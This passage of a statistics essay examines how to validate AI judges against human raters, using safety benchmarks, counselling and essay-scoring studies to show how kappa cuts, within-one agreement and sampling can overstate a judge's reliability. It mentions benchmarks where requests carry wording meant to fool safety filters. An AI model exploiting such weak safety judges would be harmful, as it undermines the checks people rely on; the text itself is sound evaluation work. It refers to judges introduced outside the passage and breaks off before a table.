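### One judge on five levels and on two

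The safety benchmark *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models comply with harmful requests in four Indian languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each reply from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance. To check its scores, two native speakers of each language independently scored 100 replies under the same rules. Mondal and colleagues report kappa for Gemini both on the five-point scale and after reducing the labels to two, with scores of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

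They also reported how many of 100 randomly chosen replies per language the judge and the humans considered successful attacks:

| Language | Kappa, five levels | Kappa, safe or unsafe | Successful attacks, humans | Successful attacks, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.84 | 49 | 54 |
| Bengali | 0.82 | 0.89 | 80 | 88 |
| Punjabi | 0.84 | 1.00 | 68 | 72 |
| Marathi | 0.73 | 0.81 | 71 | 78 |

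(For Bengali, the paper's text gives the two-way kappa as 0.84 instead of 0.89.)

Kappa is higher in every language once the labels are reduced to two, and Mondal and colleagues conclude that the judge reliably reproduces human decisions about what is safe. If the only question is safe or unsafe, some disagreements on the five-point scale, such as a 4 against a 5, were irrelevant. But reducing the labels to two does not always raise kappa. The two pathologists' unweighted kappa was 0.50 on five categories and 0.46 at the cut between 3 and 4, because many of their disagreements crossed that cut.

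The larger problem is that the benchmark's main result uses a different cutoff. Its attack success rate, the share of replies in which a model complied with a harmful request, counts only scores of 4 and 5. A reply that scores 3 is therefore unsafe in the kappa comparison but not a successful attack in the main result, so the two-way kappas don't test the decision on which that result depends.

The Punjabi results suggest that the choice of cut matters. A kappa of 1.00 means that the judge and the humans gave a 3 or more to exactly the same replies, but the judge counted 72 successful attacks and the humans counted 68. If both comparisons used the same 100 replies and the success counts used the stricter cut, the judge must have given a 4 or 5 to at least four replies that the humans rated 3.

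The judge also counted more successes than the humans in all four languages, by 4 to 8 replies out of 100. These are net differences, so the judge and the humans could have disagreed on more replies than that. A kappa calculated at a cut of 4 would have measured this disagreement directly.

### When the cut is arbitrary

Choosing the other cut would have changed some of the benchmark's findings about the models. The judge gave a 3 to 24.6% of the Punjabi replies from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, but to only 8.2% of its Hindi replies. The first row below shows the published rates for this model, and the second adds the replies that scored 3:

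| Replies counted | Bengali | Hindi | Marathi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 4 and 5 | 68.7% | 71.6% | 71.1% | 65.1% |
| Scores of 3, 4 and 5 | 80.2% | 79.8% | 88.1% | 89.7% |

Lowering the published cut by one point changes Punjabi from the language in which the model looks safest to the one in which it looks least safe. Neither cut is obviously wrong, because a 3 means that the reply partly engages with the request without fully satisfying it. Checking whether the judge agrees with people at only one cut doesn't show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of cut.

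A good argument for measures of the whole scale is that a judge validated at one cut has not been validated at the others. This matters if a company changes its policy next year, or if different teams use different cuts for the same labels. Reporting results at all four cuts largely addresses this concern, and also shows readers whether a judge's ranking depends on the cut the evaluator preferred.

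The company can also use a different cutoff for the judge's labels than for the human ones. Suppose it still defines a harmful output as one that humans rated 4 or 5, but sends reviewers everything the judge labels 3 or more. Judge B now flags the ten outputs it had lowered from 4 to 3 and the four it had lowered from 5 to 4. Its recall is 100%, and none of its flags are wrong. Judge C still misses two harmful outputs because it labelled them 1, and it also sends reviewers 26 outputs that the humans rated below 4.

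The company could therefore do better with Judge B than with Judge C if it knew in advance that Judge B always scores one point low. Real judges are rarely that regular, and an evaluator who picks the threshold and measures recall on the same sample will get an inflated result. The evaluator should pick the threshold on one set of labelled outputs and measure recall on another. Still, the low recall at a cut of 4 results from pairing Judge B with that threshold, and is a poorer measure of how well Judge B tells outputs apart.

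Reducing labels to two classes also discards severity. At a cut of 4, the judge has one miss whether it gives a 3 to an output that the human labelled 4 or a 1 to an output that the human labelled 5. A company would probably regard the second miss as far worse, because the judge labelled a severely harmful output as harmless. Listing each miss with its human and judge labels restores this information, and with fourteen harmful outputs the list is short.

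### Human disagreement near the boundary

People can disagree even when there are only two labels. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a safety benchmark in 13 language settings in which every text is either safe or unsafe under a written rule taken from AI regulations and policy documents. Five AI models supplied the labels, and the researchers kept a text only if at least four agreed.

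They then asked people to check the labels. For each language setting, they drew 20 texts of each of four types, and ten people judged each text after reading the relevant rule. Three of the types were requests to a chatbot, which were either plain, rewritten to look like professional inquiries, or given added wording designed to fool a safety filter. The fourth type was chatbot responses written to fall close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

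| Type of text | Individual human labels that match the dataset |
|---|---|
| Plain requests (seed queries) | 88.1% |
| Professional-looking requests | 82.8% |
| Requests with adversarial wording | 82.8% |
| Responses near the policy boundary | 72.6% |

Guessing would produce about 50% on each row. Agreement on the responses ranged from 69.5% in Italian to 75.0% in Chinese, so the difficulty wasn't confined to one language. Closeness to the boundary may not explain the whole gap between 88.1% and 72.6%, since responses are also a different kind of text from requests. But the gap fits the expectation that people disagree most about items near the boundary.

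Taking the majority vote of the ten people raised agreement on the responses to 82.7%, counting ties as failures to match. If each person independently had a 72.6% chance of matching the label on every response, the majority would match on about 89%. The lower observed figure suggests that the disagreements were concentrated on particular responses, where most people read the rule differently from the AI models. Adding annotators would not resolve those cases, but a clearer rule might.

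Such disagreement makes recall less certain than it looks. Judge C missed two outputs, both of which humans had rated 4. If a second group of people had rated them 3, Judge C's recall would have been 12 out of 12. Evaluators who set a cutoff therefore also need to know how often people disagree about which side of it an item belongs on. Zhao and colleagues probably understate this disagreement for ordinary data of the same kinds, because they discarded the texts on which the AI models disagreed.

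### Finding enough severe outputs

Fourteen harmful outputs are also too few to measure recall precisely. By Wilson's method, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 60% to 96% for Judge C and from about 12% to 55% for Judge B. The sample is large enough to show that Judge C catches more than Judge B at this cut, but the company can't tell from it whether Judge C will miss 4% of harmful outputs or 40%.

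An evaluator needs roughly 190 harmful outputs to estimate a recall of 86% to within five percentage points. When 7% of outputs are harmful, finding that many means labelling about 2,700 random outputs. Finding as many cases of the most common severe problem in the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied would mean reading about 250,000 conversations.

The alternative is to oversample, which means including severe items more often than they occur. Nobody knows the human labels before the humans have read the outputs, so the selection has to rely on something else, such as user complaints or the score of a second model. Suppose the company runs a cheap filter over its million outputs, and the filter marks 100,000 as suspicious. Annotators label 200 of the suspicious outputs and 450 of the others:

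| Group | Outputs | Labelled | Outputs each label represents | Humans say 4 or 5 | Judge also says 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 100,000 | 200 | 500 | 120 | 108 |
| The rest | 900,000 | 450 | 2,000 | 5 | 1 |

The 650 labels yield 125 harmful outputs, compared with about 45 from a random sample of the same size. The judge caught 109 of the 125, or 87%. But that figure is too high for the full million, because suspicious outputs are heavily overrepresented and the judge finds them easier. Each labelled output has to count for the number of outputs it represents. Let $N_s$ be the number of outputs in group $s$, $n_s$ the number labelled, $h_s$ the number that humans place at or above the cut and $t_s$ the number of those that the judge places there too. Then

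$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\sum_s \frac{N_s}{n_s}\,t_s}{\sum_s \frac{N_s}{n_s}\,h_s} = \frac{500 \times 108 + 2{,}000 \times 1}{500 \times 120 + 2{,}000 \times 5} = \frac{56{,}000}{70{,}000} = 80\%$$

The estimate now depends heavily on the five harmful outputs in the second group. If the judge had caught three of them instead of one, the estimate would be 86%. Oversampling reduces the labelling needed to find harmful outputs, but it cannot remove the uncertainty about those the filter misses, so labelling a fair number of outputs that look harmless is worthwhile. Labelling only the outputs that the judge flagged would be useless for estimating recall, because recall would be 100% by construction.

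Vanbelle and colleagues recommend using simulation to choose the sample size before a study begins. The researcher assumes a label distribution and a level of agreement, generates a thousand artificial datasets, and counts how many give a sufficiently narrow confidence interval. In one example, with three categories and an expected QWK of 0.75, five observers and 30 recordings gave an interval no wider than 0.20 in 81% of the simulated datasets. With 60 recordings, the share was almost 100%. An evaluator could choose the sample size for estimating recall in the same way, with the proportion of severe items as one of the assumptions.

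Oversampling also changes kappa, sometimes usefully. Suppose the sample had 40 outputs at each of the five levels, and each judge made the same kinds of error at the same rates as before. The linear kappa of the judge that never goes above 3 would fall from 0.88 to 0.57, while Judge C's would rise from 0.85 to 0.91. The upper cuts would have much more weight, so a failure there would show up in kappa. Vanbelle and colleagues advise researchers to report the distribution of items over the scale for this reason. A kappa of 0.91 from a balanced sample doesn't predict the kappa on ordinary traffic, where most outputs are harmless.

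## How much within-one agreement needs no skill

Judge A is easy to detect because its agreement table has only one non-empty column. Most validations report a percentage without the table, so a reader has to know what percentage a judge that ignored the outputs would get. That percentage depends on how many labels the scale has and how often people use each one.

### Chance agreement on short and long scales

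Suppose two annotators use all $k$ labels equally often and label independently of each other. Every cell of their agreement table then has the same probability, $1/k^2$. The diagonal has $k$ cells, so they agree exactly on $1/k$ of the items by chance. A one-point tolerance adds the $k-1$ cells on each side of the diagonal:

$$\text{Chance within-one} = \frac{k + 2(k-1)}{k^2} = \frac{3k-2}{k^2}$$

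The last column below gives the score of a judge that always answers with the same label, which can be any label except the two at the ends of the scale. That label is within one point of three of the $k$ labels, counting itself.

| Labels on the scale | Exact, by chance | Within-one, by chance | Within-one, constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 77.8% | 100% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
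| 5 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 38.8% | 42.9% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 28.0% | 30.0% |

One point is a quarter of the range of a five-point scale but only a ninth of the range of a ten-point scale. Within-one agreement of 90% is therefore much easier to reach with five labels than with ten.

Stemler warns that the tolerance inflates agreement on short scales, and writes that within-one agreement below 90% would be surprising on a scale from 1 to 4. Chance alone would produce only 62.5% if all four labels were equally common. But a judge that always answers 2 misses only the items that people labelled 4, so it reaches 90% whenever those make up a tenth of the items or fewer. A judge that always answers 3 also reaches 90% if the label 1 is that rare. People often use at least one of the two end labels for a tenth of the items or fewer.

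Scale length also affects chance-corrected measures, but in the other direction. In *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories*, Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer simulated two raters who labelled 200 items on scales of 2 to 100 points. They held exact agreement at a fixed level, such as 60%, and ran each condition 10,000 times. Reliability, measured by a statistic equivalent to QWK, rose steeply as scales lengthened to seven points and hardly at all beyond that. At 60% exact agreement, it was 0.54 on the seven-point scale and 0.59 on the 100-point scale.

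Chance agreement explains most of this. If labels are equally common and the 40% of disagreements are scattered evenly over the other cells, QWK works out at $(0.60 - 1/k)/(1 - 1/k)$, or 0.53 for seven points and 0.60 for a hundred. Between two points and seven, $1/k$ falls from 50% to 14%, and after that it has little further to fall. Under the same assumptions, within-one agreement would drop from 100% on a two-point scale to 76% on a five-point scale and 71% on a seven-point scale. The same pair of raters would look better by one measure and worse by the other as the scale grew longer. (Real raters mostly disagree by a point, so their within-one agreement would fall less.)

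### Chance agreement when labels cluster

People rarely use all the labels equally often. If two annotators labelled at random but used each label as often as the humans did in the example of 200 outputs, they would on average agree exactly on 52% of outputs and come within one point on 77%.

Labels can also pile up in the middle, as they often do when the lowest and highest levels are reserved for exceptional cases. The table compares several distributions:

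| Shares of labels 1 to 5 | Exact, by chance | Within-one, by chance | Best constant answer | Its within-one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20% | 20% | 52% | 2, 3 or 4 | 60% |
| 70, 15, 8, 5, 2% | 52% | 77% | 2 | 93% |
| 2, 18, 60, 18, 2% | 43% | 87% | 3 | 96% |
| 45, 5, 45, 4, 1% | 41% | 54% | 2 | 95% |
| 50, 0, 0, 0, 50% | 50% | 50% | Any except 3 | 50% |

The distribution centred on 3 has lower exact chance agreement than the harm example but higher within-one chance agreement. Its most common label has two neighbours, which together account for 36% of the labels. In the harm example, the most common label is at the end of the scale, so it has only one neighbour, which accounts for 15%.

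Chance within-one agreement is high when the popular labels are next to each other. Clustering alone doesn't raise it, as the last row shows. If half the outputs are harmless and half are severely harmful, the two popular labels are four points apart, so the tolerance adds nothing.

### Why the best constant answer is the score to beat

A judge that always answers $c$ is within a point of every item that people labelled $c-1$, $c$ or $c+1$. Let $h_i$ be the share of items that people labelled $i$, counting labels beyond the ends of the scale as 0. The judge's within-one agreement is then

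$$W_c = h_{c-1} + h_c + h_{c+1}$$

The best constant answer is the middle of the three neighbouring labels with the largest combined share, even if that middle label is rare. In the fourth row of the table, people labelled only 5% of the items 2, but a judge that always answers 2 is within one point on 95% of all items, because the items labelled 1 or 3 also count. The judge's exact agreement is only 5%, which would make the problem clear.

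With a one-point tolerance, always giving the answer at the end of the scale never scores higher than always giving the one next to it. Always answering 2 matches every 1 and 2, as always answering 1 does, but also matches the 3s. On the 200 outputs, always answering 1 scores 85% and always answering 2 scores 93%. This is why I made the invented Judge A answer 2, although 1 ("harmless") would be the more natural guess.

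The best constant answer also sets a higher bar than chance agreement does. If a judge ignores the items and gives label $c$ with probability $q_c$, its expected within-one agreement is

$$\sum_{c} q_c W_c$$

This is a weighted average of the scores of the constant answers, so no method of labelling without reading the items can have a higher expected score than the best constant answer. In the harm example, two annotators who imitate the human distribution at random reach 77%, and someone who knows only which labels are common can reach 93%.

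On a five-point scale, giving every item the same best-chosen answer yields at least 50% within-one agreement, whatever the human labels are. Always answering 2 is within one point of labels 1, 2 and 3, and always answering 4 is within one point of 3, 4 and 5. Together they cover every label, so at least one of them must be within one point on at least half the items. The corresponding minimum for exact agreement is 20%, because the most common of five labels must account for at least a fifth of the items.

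### Counselling sessions rated 4 and 5

Ratings of quality tend to cluster near the top of the scale, and ratings of harm near the bottom. *PsychAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI counsellors on 522 dialogues. Two graduate students with training related to psychology and one automated judge, Gemini 3, rated each dialogue from 1 to 5 on ethics, interaction, intervention and perception, so each rater gave 2,088 scores. Under the rubric, 3 was the default and 5 was to be used sparingly, but 4s and 5s made up between 78.8% and 81.7% of each rater's scores.

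Yang and colleagues report exact agreement and QWK for each pair of raters, and write that nearly all the disagreements were within one point. They give average scores, all close to 4.0, instead of the number of ratings at each level, so chance agreement has to be estimated. The two humans disagreed on 25.8% of ratings. If every disagreement was one point, the average squared distance between their ratings was about 0.258. Their QWK of 0.675 then implies that the average squared distance expected by chance was 0.258/(1 − 0.675), or about 0.79.

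A distribution with 20% 3s, 60% 4s and 20% 5s fits these figures closely. Its average is 4.0, 80% of its ratings are 4 or 5, and its squared distance by chance is 0.80. Replacing half the 3s with 2s, while keeping the average at 4.0, would double that distance to 1.60. The raters must therefore have used 1 and 2 very rarely. The estimates in the last two rows assume the 20/60/20 distribution:

| Who is compared | Exact agreement | Within-one agreement | QWK |
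|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 74.2% | Nearly 100% | 0.675 |
| Judge and first human | 78.7% | Nearly 100% | 0.770 |
| Judge and second human | 90.3% | Nearly 100% | 0.877 |
| Independent raters (estimate) | 44% | 92% | 0 |
| A judge that always answers 4 (estimate) | 60% | Nearly 100% | 0 |

The exact figures and QWK show that Gemini 3 recognised differences that the humans also saw. We can't conclude this from the within-one figures, because a judge that answered 4 to everything would have matched them.

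Within-one agreement also can't show how the judge's scoring differed across the three counsellors. The first human put Qwen3-Max, a general-purpose model, 0.20 points ahead of TheraMind, a system built for counselling. The second human put it 0.38 points ahead, and the judge 0.47. All three raters ranked the counsellors in the same order, but the judge's gap was more than twice the first human's. On average, the judge scored Qwen3-Max 0.10 points higher than that human did and TheraMind 0.17 points lower, and these shifts nearly cancel out in the overall average. Yang and colleagues treat the judge as a complement to human raters, not a replacement, which seems right given these shifts.

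### Low averages in a student safety benchmark

Safety scores can cluster at the low end when the scale runs from unsafe to safe. *CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 language models respond to students who may be at risk, for example because they are anxious about failing. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each response from 1 to 5 on whether it detected the risk, recognised the student's emotional state and suited the student. When the models saw only the student's question, overall averages ranged from 1.57 to 2.42 across models and languages.

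A model's average score limits how many of its scores can be 4 or 5. Each such score is at least three points above the minimum of 1, so if the average is $m$, they can make up at most $(m-1)/3$ of the total. For the model with an average of 1.57, that is 19%, so a judge that always answered 2 would have come within a point of Claude Haiku 4.5 on at least 81% of that model's scores. For the model with the highest average, 2.42, the same judge would have done so on at least 53%, and possibly many more.

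The best constant answer may also change within a single experiment. When Jia and colleagues gave the models a profile of each student, average scores rose above 3 in several of the 15 risk areas. A baseline calculated only from responses written without profiles may be badly wrong for responses written with them.

The benchmark's validation uses correlation, which gives no credit to a judge that scores every case the same. Ten experts rated 4,000 cases, and the judge's average safety scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the experts' average scores. But correlation stays the same if all the judge's scores shift by the same amount, and one of the benchmark's main findings, that no model averages as much as 2.5 out of 5, depends on the level of the scores as well as their order. Exact agreement, or the difference between the judge's average and the experts', would test that finding more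 directly.

### Judges that use only part of the scale

The judge's label distribution matters as well as the humans'. Westminster City Council, in London, tested a chatbot that answers questions from its website. Knights, Conlan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance*, had two people and GPT-4.1-nano score 118 of the chatbot's conversations, using three-point scales for qualities such as fluency and relevance. On conciseness, the judge never gave the lowest score, favoured the middle one, and was much less likely than the people to give higher scores.

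Within-one agreement would be useless for finding this problem, because the middle label on a three-point scale is within one point of both other labels. Knights and colleagues found it with a regression that tested whether the judge tended to score higher or lower than people. The regression showed no clear difference on the other six measures, which included yes-or-no safety questions.

However, that test compares only how high the scores are overall, so a judge that gave out the human scores in random order would be expected to pass, even though its scores wouldn't depend on what the conversations contained. Agreement on individual conversations has to be checked separately, against a baseline for judges that don't read them.

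Prompting may affect how a judge uses a scale. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score before it prints one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the spread of these probabilities on a nine-point scale, both when judges answered immediately and when they first wrote out their reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting). On one set of test questions, reasoning cut GPT-4o's average standard deviation from about 0.8 points to 0.3. It also narrowed the spread for Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model.

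This finding concerns the judge's uncertainty about one response, and doesn't show that its labels cluster across responses. A judge could be nearly certain that one response deserves a 2 and another an 8. Narrow probabilities for a response would make the judge repeat its label when asked again, but that doesn't show that it agrees with people.

Another result from Wang and colleagues is closer to the question. They gave judges pairs of responses, one of which people had preferred, and took the most probable score for each. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o gave both responses the same score in 17% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. Extending the scale from 9 points to 99 changed these figures only to 20% and 24%. A longer scale therefore doesn't guarantee finer distinctions, and the chance figures for ten or more labels will be too low if a judge uses only a few of them. (Both models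 date from 2024, and newer ones may use long scales better.)

### Printing the baseline beside the score

The simplest remedy is to report the best constant answer together with the judge's result. It takes only the human label counts, so an evaluator can work it out in a minute, and a reader can do the same for any study that publishes those counts. For the 200 outputs, the best constant answer is 1 for exact agreement (70%) and 2 for within-one agreement (93%):

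| Judge | Exact agreement | Points above always answering 1 | Within-one agreement | Points above always answering 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | −55 | 93% | 0 |
| B | 70% | 0 | 100% | 7 |
| C | 94% | 24 | 94% | 1 |

The baseline reveals Judge A's lack of skill under within-one agreement and Judge B's under exact agreement. A judge that always answers 2 is within one point on all but 14 of the 200 outputs, the 4s and 5s, so the tolerance leaves little room to do better. Judge C comes within one point on 12 of those 14, but it misses 10 harmless outputs that the constant judge gets, because it labelled them 3. Its net gain is two outputs, or one percentage point, which is far too small to distinguish a good judge from a useless one.

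A small gap between a judge and the baseline therefore means that this measure, on this sample, can't show whether the judge is good or bad. Kappa also removes the credit for constant answers, but a baseline keeps the result in plain percentages and shows how difficult the sample is.

The evaluator picks the best constant answer after seeing the human labels, which slightly inflates that answer's agreement in small samples. This hardly matters with 200 outputs and one constant answer clearly ahead of the others, but with 20 outputs it would be fairer to choose the answer from an earlier set of labels.

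### Averaging over the human labels

Another remedy is to stop common labels from dominating the score. The evaluator calculates within-one agreement separately for the outputs that humans labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and then takes the plain average of the five results. With $n_i$ for the number of outputs that humans labelled $i$, and cells outside the table counted as 0, this is

$$\text{Averaged within-one} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{n_{i,i-1}+n_{ii}+n_{i,i+1}}{n_i}$$

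| Human label | Outputs | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 2 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10 | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the five | | 60% | 100% | 95% |
| Ordinary within-one | 200 | 93% | 100% | 94% |

Judge A's score falls from 93% to 60%, which is the highest any constant answer can get. An answer of 2, 3 or 4 is within one point of three of the five labels, and each label now counts equally, however many outputs have it. The baseline on a five-point scale is therefore always 60% if the sample contains all five labels.

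The council's other test shows why this separation matters. Knights and colleagues used eight language models to label which of 23 themes, such as repair communications, appeared in each of 721 responses to a satisfaction survey. Most themes were absent from most responses, so a model could achieve high overall accuracy by usually answering "absent". Six models were more than 80% accurate against a human analyst's coding, including the three smallest, which rarely reported that a theme was present. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models that didn't exceed 80%, found 82.5% of the themes the analyst had marked, although only about a fifth of its positive answers matched the analyst's.

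Knights and colleagues found this by calculating separate scores for present and absent themes, equivalent to the positive and negative agreement described earlier. GPT-4o-mini, the model they considered the best compromise, scored 38.0% on present themes and 91.6% on absent ones. If accuracy were averaged over the two human labels, a model that always answered "absent" would score 50%, however rare the themes were.

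The main drawback of averaging is that the result depends heavily on rare labels. The four outputs that humans labelled 5 now determine a fifth of the score, so if Judge C had missed one of them by two points, its average would have fallen by five percentage points. Each harmless output it misses lowers the average by only about 0.14 percentage points, so the ten it labelled 3 have little effect, although they would be false alarms at a cut of 3. The averaged score is best read alongside the ordinary one and the number of outputs at each level.

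Averaging within-one agreement equally across labels also fails if the sample lacks some of the labels. In the counselling study, raters almost never used 1 or 2. If an evaluator averaged over only 3, 4 and 5, a judge that always answered 4 would still score 100%. Including the few 1s and 2s would lower that score, but then a handful of ratings would make up two-fifths of the average.

Judge B keeps its 100% within-one agreement because averaging, like the correction for chance, doesn't change which differences count as errors. If the evaluator averages exact agreement in the same way, Judge B scores 100% on the outputs labelled 1 and 0% on the other four levels, which averages to 20%, the same as Judge A.

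## When a one-point difference is noise and when it is error

Whether a one-point tolerance is safe depends on what causes the differences. Essay testers defend the tolerance by arguing that careful readers differ over borderline work. A judge's one-point differences of that kind go in both directions and largely cancel out, but differences that all go the same way add up.

Suppose every output has a true label, and each of two annotators gives that label 80% of the time, goes one point too high 10% of the time and one point too low 10% of the time. They slip independently of each other. Away from the ends of the scale, they agree exactly when both are right, both too high or both too low:

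$$0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.66$$

They are two points apart only when one is too high and the other too low, which happens on 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2% of items. Their within-one agreement is therefore 98%. Judge B has similar figures, although none of its errors are random:

| Who is compared | Exact | Within one | Second is lower | Second is higher | Average signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
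| Two annotators who slip at random | 66% | 98% | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Humans and Judge B | 70% | 100% | 30% | 0% | −0.30 |

The signed difference on an item is the judge's label minus the human's, and its average over all items is

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} (j-i)\,n_{ij}$$

This equals the difference between the two average labels, which for Judge B is 1.24 − 1.54 = −0.30. The sign matters because without it, the average distance is 0.30 points for Judge B and 0.36 for the random pair, which makes Judge B look slightly better. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports the average absolute error alongside correlation to catch uniformly strict judges. This error measures how far off a judge is, but not in which direction.

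A simple test is to count how many differences go each way. If up and down are equally likely, 20 differences will split 15 to 5 or more unevenly only about 4% of the time. All 60 of Judge B's differences go down, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion billion samples.

This test can mistake random error for bias when most labels are at the end of the scale. If the human labels were perfectly accurate and the judge made random one-point errors, some of the 140 harmless outputs would rise to 2, but none could fall below 1. The judge's average on the 200 outputs would then be about 0.07 points too high even without bias. This effect only raises the average, so it can't explain Judge B's low average.

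### Borderline films and cautious radiologists

Some items really are hard to place between two categories. Tran, Dolgun and Demirhan (2021), in *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures*, say that a grey zone occurs when raters cannot or do not clearly distinguish two neighbouring categories. Their example comes from an earlier study in which two radiologists classified breast films from 85 patients:

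| Radiologist A | B: normal | B: benign disease | B: suspected cancer | B: cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 21 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Benign disease | 4 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 22 |
| Suspected cancer | 3 | 9 | 15 | 2 | 29 |
| Cancer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 28 | 38 | 16 | 3 | 85 |

The radiologists agreed exactly on 64% of the patients and within one category on 96%. Benign disease and early cancer can look alike on film, so disagreement between those categories is unsurprising. But Radiologist A suspected cancer in nine patients whose disease Radiologist B considered benign, while the reverse happened once. The similarity on film doesn't explain that imbalance. Tran and colleagues suggest that Radiologist A chose the more serious category when in doubt, to avoid missing a cancer.

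The average signed difference barely shows this pattern. With the categories numbered from 1 to 4, Radiologist A's average is 1.98 and Radiologist B's is 1.93. Radiologist A was more cautious about cancer but less so about benign disease, calling twelve patients normal whom Radiologist B put in the benign category, while the reverse happened with four. The two tendencies nearly cancel, so analysts have to count signed differences separately at each boundary between categories.

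Tran and colleagues also calculated that if the radiologists had agreed that the nine disputed patients were benign, unweighted kappa would have risen from 0.47 to 0.61 and QWK from 0.67 to 0.72. They then simulated agreement tables with and without a grey zone, holding the true level of agreement constant, for scales of three to six categories and samples of 50 to 1,000 items. The grey zone usually made the coefficients less accurate. It had little effect with 50 items and more with larger samples, as one would expect of a systematic error, since collecting more data reduces only the random error.

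*Detection of grey zones in inter-rater agreement studies* (Demirhan and Yilmaz, 2023) introduces a way to find grey zones, based partly on the symmetry model. Under this model, each cell of the agreement table should have about the same count as its mirror image across the diagonal. Two annotators who make random errors at the same rates produce such a table, even if most items are harmless. The 9 and the 1 in the radiologists' table are mirror cells, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

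The same thing can happen with an automated judge if someone changes its instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell whether a monitored system has changed or the judge has. To imitate an unannounced change in scoring policy, the researchers had the same model rescore about 1,500 answers from 0 to 4 with a harsher prompt. The prompt included the instruction "when torn between two adjacent scores always choose the lower". A judge that follows this rule changes its label only on borderline items, and only downwards.

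### Judges that disagree with themselves

When two people differ by a point, they may have read the rubric differently. Running the same model judge again with the same prompt rules out that explanation, so any change in the label comes from randomness in the model's output. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times each on several labelling tasks. In one task, from the SummaC benchmark, the models decided whether a summary was consistent with its source. In another, from MT-Bench, they decided which of two chatbots had answered better or declared a tie.

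| Judge | Agreement with itself, SummaC (alpha) | Agreement with itself, MT-Bench (alpha) | SummaC accuracy, one run | SummaC accuracy, majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% |

Accuracy is averaged over the two human labels, so guessing gives 50%. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. When Haldar and Hockenmaier had the models rate summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 agreed with themselves fairly well on coherence and consistency but poorly on fluency. Alpha doesn't show how many of the differences between runs were one point, so the study is good evidence that judges are noisy but weaker evidence that their ratings vary by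 no more than one point.

The accuracy figures show that little of the error was noise. If each run of Qwen 3 had an independent 79.4% chance of being right on each summary, a majority of three runs would be right about 89% of the time. The majority was actually right 80.6% of the time, so most of the model's errors recurred from run to run, and voting can't remove those.

Turning off random sampling makes the judge give the same item the same score every time. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that this lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the ordinary variation between runs.

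Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preprint by an independent researcher, compares random variation with severity directly. Twelve language models scored 977 Brazilian school essays at least three times each on five competencies. Each competency has six levels, worth 0 to 200 points in steps of 40. One or two runs were enough for a judge's scores to be reasonably repeatable, but the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on the 1,000-point total. Spread over five competencies, that is 44 points each, or slightly more than one level. All twelve had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation gave no hint of the gap. (The human scores came from practice-essay websites and may be unreliable, but the gap between the judges doesn't depend on them.)

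### The highest score a perfect judge could get

Noise in the human labels also limits the agreement any judge can reach. In the model of random slips, a judge that always gave the true label would match one human annotator on only 80% of items. An evaluator who took the human label as correct would count the other 20% as the judge's errors.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculates the corresponding limit for QWK. The method treats each human score as a true score plus a random error that averages zero and is independent of the other rater's error. Let $\rho_1$ be the intraclass correlation for one rater, the share of variance that comes from real differences between essays. If both raters are equally noisy, the corresponding share for the average of their scores is

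$$\rho_Y = \frac{2\rho_1}{1+\rho_1}$$

This is higher because averaging cancels some of the error. Uto then derives two ceilings for a model's QWK against the averaged score:

$$\text{Theoretical ceiling} = \sqrt{\rho_Y} \qquad\qquad \text{Human-like ceiling} = \sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_Y}$$

A model that predicted every true score exactly would reach the theoretical ceiling, and one that made errors as large as a single human rater's would reach the human-like ceiling.

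For example, suppose 20% of items have a true label of 2, 60% a 3 and 20% a 4. The true labels have a variance of 0.4, and the random slips add 0.2, so $\rho_1$ is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. The QWK between two annotators would be about 0.67, just under the usual pass mark of 0.70, even though they agree within one point on 98% of items. The human-like ceiling would be 0.73 and the theoretical ceiling 0.89.

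Uto calculated the ceilings for two public collections of essays. ASAP is the set from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, and ELLIPSE contains essays by people learning English, scored on six traits. The table gives averages over the essay questions or traits, with the stronger of the two models that Uto lists for each collection:

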